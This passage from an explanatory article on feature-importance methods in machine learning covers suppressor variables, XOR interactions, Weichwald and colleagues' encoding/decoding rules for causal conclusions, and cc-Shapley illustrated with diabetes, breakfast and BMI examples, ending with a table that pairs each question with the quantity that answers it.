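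The auditor's question of what would change the output is also ambiguous. Entering a different group into the software changes the output. But if the applicant had really belonged to the other group, the test result would also have differed, and the output would have stayed the same. Similarly, a real change in the heartbeat reaches both channels and cancels out. Janzing and colleagues deliberately analyse only changes to the numbers entered into the model. For that question, the gradient is a better answer than the activation pattern, and the suppressor should have a non-zero score. It is a mistake to use the same score for a different purpose. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) criticises researchers for proposing explanation methods without showing that they serve any particular purpose.

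### Features that are informative only together

Another objection is that suppressors do add information. Suppose the signal and the heartbeat are each 1 or −1, with all combinations equally common. The first channel, which is their sum, is then 2, 0 or −2. Half the time it is 0, and the signal is equally likely to be 1 or −1. One bit is enough information to decide between two equally likely answers. The first channel provides 0.5 bits on average, the heartbeat channel provides none on its own, and the two together provide 1 bit. Discarding the heartbeat channel would lose half the information about the signal.

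*xplainfi* (2026), which presents software for measuring feature importance, distinguishes methods that detect a feature's association with the target on its own from those that detect its association once other features are known. Raskutti and colleagues add that a feature can be necessary for one type of model without providing any extra information. If x₂ and the target both always equal x₁², x₂ provides no information beyond x₁, but a linear model can't predict the target without x₂.

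Supporters of the association requirement agree that the heartbeat channel helps. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe credit its help to the first channel, because it makes that channel easier to interpret. The justification for this choice is causal, because the signal reaches only the first channel. The data alone don't justify it, since the extra half bit is available only when both channels are present.

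The requirement has a more serious problem when no single feature is associated with the target. Let x₁ and x₂ each be 1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and let

y = x₁x₂.

This is the XOR ("exclusive or") problem, because y depends on whether exactly one of the features is −1. Whatever value x₁ has, y is 1 half the time, and the same is true for x₂, but together they determine y completely. If only features associated with the target on their own can be important, neither x₁ nor x₂ would count as important. Haufe and colleagues' example of scientific discovery is a disease that depends on a complex interaction between unknown genetic factors, and a strict version of their rule could prevent that discovery.

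The same research group accepts that one-feature measures are not enough. *cc-Shapley* illustrates this with a product of two features, but its printed example uses the values 0 and 1, for which each feature is associated with the product. For the argument to work, the values would have to be −1 and 1. In practice, the group also allows features to count as important when they are associated with the target only in combination, as in the tetromino benchmark's XOR task, PatternQLR's products of features, and the three-feature example in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*.

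We could try to state this as a rule: a group of features counts as important if it is associated with the target and no smaller part of it is. Both XOR features would qualify. The heartbeat channel would not, because the channel it helps is already associated with the signal. But the rule fails when noise scrambles a signal completely. Suppose a sensor records

x₂ = yx₁,

where x₁ is random noise with values 1 and −1 that we have also recorded. Multiplying both sides by x₁ gives y = x₁x₂, because x₁² is always 1. The data are identical to those of the XOR problem, but x₁ is now pure noise and acts as a suppressor. No analysis of the data could tell the two situations apart. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) uses a scrambled feature like this to show that permutation importance can be non-zero for a feature that is independent of the target.

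Interactions are also hard to detect in practice. Raskutti and colleagues simulated a problem with three XOR pairs among 18 features. Retraining a model without an informative feature should lower its accuracy, but with 500 examples this method failed because the model had not learned the interactions well enough. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) points out that XOR is difficult because of the function itself, since the features are already independent and removing correlations would not help.

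### What relevance shows about cause

To tell an XOR feature from scrambling noise, we need to know how the data arose. Researchers who run brain experiments know part of this, namely whether the recording came before or after the event they are studying. Weichwald and colleagues used this order to work out which causal conclusions an analysis can support.

They call a feature relevant in an encoding model if it is associated with the stimulus or response on its own, and relevant in a decoding model if it is still associated with the stimulus or response once all the other features are known. The table gives their rules, first for each model alone and then for both together.

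| Relevant in encoding | Relevant in decoding | If a stimulus comes first | If behaviour follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not tested | Effect of the stimulus | Possible cause of the behaviour |
| No | Not tested | Not an effect | Not a cause |
| Not tested | Yes or no | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Yes | Yes | Effect, direct or indirect | Possible cause |
| Yes | No | Indirect effect | Not a direct cause |
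| No | Yes | Not an effect, but provides context | Not a cause, but provides context |
| No | No | Neither | Neither |

As an example of an experiment where the stimulus comes first, suppose researchers play high and low tones in random order and record three brain areas:

A = tone + alertness + noise

B = A + further noise

C = alertness

Areas A and B are associated with the tone, so both are effects of it, but area C is not associated with it. The best linear decoder subtracts C from A, so the weights of A, B and C are in the proportion 1, 0 and −1. B is irrelevant for decoding because it adds no information about the tone to what A provides. Combining the two models shows that B responds to the tone only indirectly and that C provides context, in this case as a suppressor. Using only the decoder's weights to find the effects of the tone would wrongly include C and miss B.

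When behaviour follows the recording, the rules allow weaker conclusions, because researchers can't randomise the response. Weichwald and colleagues discuss a published claim that the amygdala improves memory by influencing the hippocampus:

amygdala → hippocampus → memory.

If this is true, amygdala activity should be associated with later memory, but not once we know the activity of the hippocampus. Suppose an experiment confirms both predictions. The amygdala is then relevant in encoding and irrelevant in decoding. But the same results would follow from

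amygdala ← hippocampus → memory,

where the amygdala has no influence on memory at all. The experiment therefore shows only that the amygdala is not a direct cause. Even the hippocampus, which is relevant in both models, is only a possible cause, because an unrecorded process might influence both it and memory.

Weichwald and colleagues applied the rules to EEG recordings from 18 people, who saw an instruction either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. They concluded that the instruction directly affected rhythms over sensorimotor areas, visual areas or both, and that rhythms in the precuneus and anterior cingulate cortex changed only as a result of other brain processes. An effect is "direct" here if no other recorded feature explains it, so recording more features could change the conclusion.

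The rules assume faithfulness, which means that effects never cancel exactly. The scrambled sensor violates this assumption because y affects x₂ without creating any association between them. The rules also assume that the tests detect every association. A test can miss a weak one, so conclusions that depend on a feature being irrelevant need particular caution.

Under these rules, the weights of a linear model are also useful. If all the variables are jointly Gaussian, an activation pattern shows which features are relevant in encoding, and the weights of an unpenalised least-squares model show which are relevant in decoding. Using both reveals more about cause than using either alone.

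### Causal knowledge and a misleading sign

*cc-Shapley* (short for "causal context Shapley") builds causal knowledge into the importance score. Martin and Haufe introduce the method with a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. In their simplified model,

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise,

where diabetes is 1 for the 15% of patients who have it and 0 for the rest. The carbohydrates in one breakfast have no effect on whether the patient has diabetes, but they do affect what the glucose reading means. With the averages and spreads that Martin and Haufe chose, a reading of 135 on its own implies a 37% chance of diabetes. If we also know that the carbohydrate intake was 90, the chance falls to 2%, because the breakfast explains the high reading. If the intake was only 40, the chance rises to 98%.

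For the patient with a reading of 135 and an intake of 90, carbohydrates contribute nothing alone and lower the probability by 35 percentage points once we know the reading. The ordinary Shapley value is the average of these two contributions, about −18 percentage points. Someone could take this to mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

Each step of the ordinary calculation compares two expected values:

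E[y | xⱼ, other features] − E[y | other features].

The causal version changes how we treat the other features:

E[y | xⱼ, do(other features)] − E[y | do(other features)].

"Do" means that someone sets those features instead of observing them. If a technician typed in a glucose reading of 135, the reading would carry no information about the patient, and learning about the breakfast would not change the 15% chance of diabetes. Carbohydrates therefore get a score of zero. The score for glucose stays the same because nothing in this model influences both breakfast and diabetes, so setting the patient's breakfast gives the same result as observing it.

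In a second simulated example, the patient doesn't eat, and the features are BMI, blood glucose and average blood sugar. A high BMI raises the risk of diabetes, but it also affects the blood values in other ways. On its own, BMI is positively related to diabetes. Among patients with the same blood values, however, a high BMI can make diabetes less likely, because it partly explains those values. The ordinary Shapley value gives a weight of one third to BMI alone and two thirds to the comparisons that include blood values. The negative comparisons therefore outweigh the positive one, and a high BMI appears to lower the risk. When Martin and Haufe intervene to set the blood values, the negative relation disappears and the score becomes positive.

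The negative relation is valid for prediction, and a doctor who already has the blood results should take it into account. It misleads only someone who reads it as the effect of BMI on diabetes risk.

The corrected score for BMI is the same as its score in a one-feature analysis, so this example doesn't show an advantage over simpler methods. The advantage appears when features interact. In the XOR problem, cc-Shapley gives importance to both x₁ and x₂ if both cause y, but only to x₂ if x₁ is noise that scrambles the sensor reading x₂. The data are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the causal diagram that the researcher supplies.

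A non-zero cc-Shapley value doesn't show that a feature causes the target. In the breakfast example, glucose gets a high score although it is an effect of diabetes. *cc-Shapley* compares this method, which measures association, with two other causal versions. The first, do-Shapley, measures cause by also setting the feature itself from outside and measuring the effect on the target. It gives zero to both glucose and carbohydrates, which is right for someone looking for a way to prevent diabetes. The second, causal Shapley values, measures the model's use of a feature by its effect on the output. It gives carbohydrates a negative score, which correctly describes how the output would change if a different number were entered.

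The main difficulty with cc-Shapley is that researchers rarely know the full causal diagram, and the method assumes that no hidden variable influences several of the others. It also needs two fitted models for every combination of the other features, and with 20 features there are 524,288 combinations for each feature scored. The scores also no longer add up to the difference between the prediction and the average. For the patient with a large breakfast, the predicted probability is 0.13 below average, but the scores are 0.04 for glucose and 0 for carbohydrates.

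Martin and Haufe tested an algorithm that infers the causal diagram from the data on 3,000 random linear systems with eight features. When the context feature was mainly a collider, observing it often considerably changed the importance of the feature under study, while setting it from outside left that importance almost unchanged. The algorithm relies on the noise not being Gaussian, so this success may not carry over to other data.

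### Which quantity answers which question

Raskutti and colleagues recommend judging each method by the kind of irrelevance it is meant to detect, rather than looking for one correct definition of importance. They warn that a score of zero doesn't always establish irrelevance. For example, two variables with zero correlation can still have a nonlinear relationship. The table extends their classification and adds the result for a pure suppressor, assuming unlimited data.

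| Question | Quantity that answers it | Result for a pure suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Is the feature associated with the target on its own? | Mutual information, or covariance for linear associations | Zero |
| Does the feature vary with a linear model's output? | Activation pattern | Zero for unpenalised least squares |
| Does the feature add information to the other features? | Association with the target once the others are known | Not zero |
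| Does this type of model need the feature? | Increase in error after retraining without it | Not zero if the model can use it to cancel noise |
| Would the output change if only this input changed? | Gradient for small changes, marginal SHAP for larger ones | Not zero if the model uses it |
| Would the output change if the measured thing itself changed? | Output after a real or simulated intervention that also updates the other features | Zero if the noise cancels completely |
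| Does a stimulus affect the feature? | Association with the stimulus in a randomised experiment | Zero |
| Would changing the feature change the target? | Intervention on the feature, or a calculation from a known causal model | Zero |
| Is the feature informative in combination with others, apart from cancelling their noise? | cc-Shapley with a known causal diagram | Zero |
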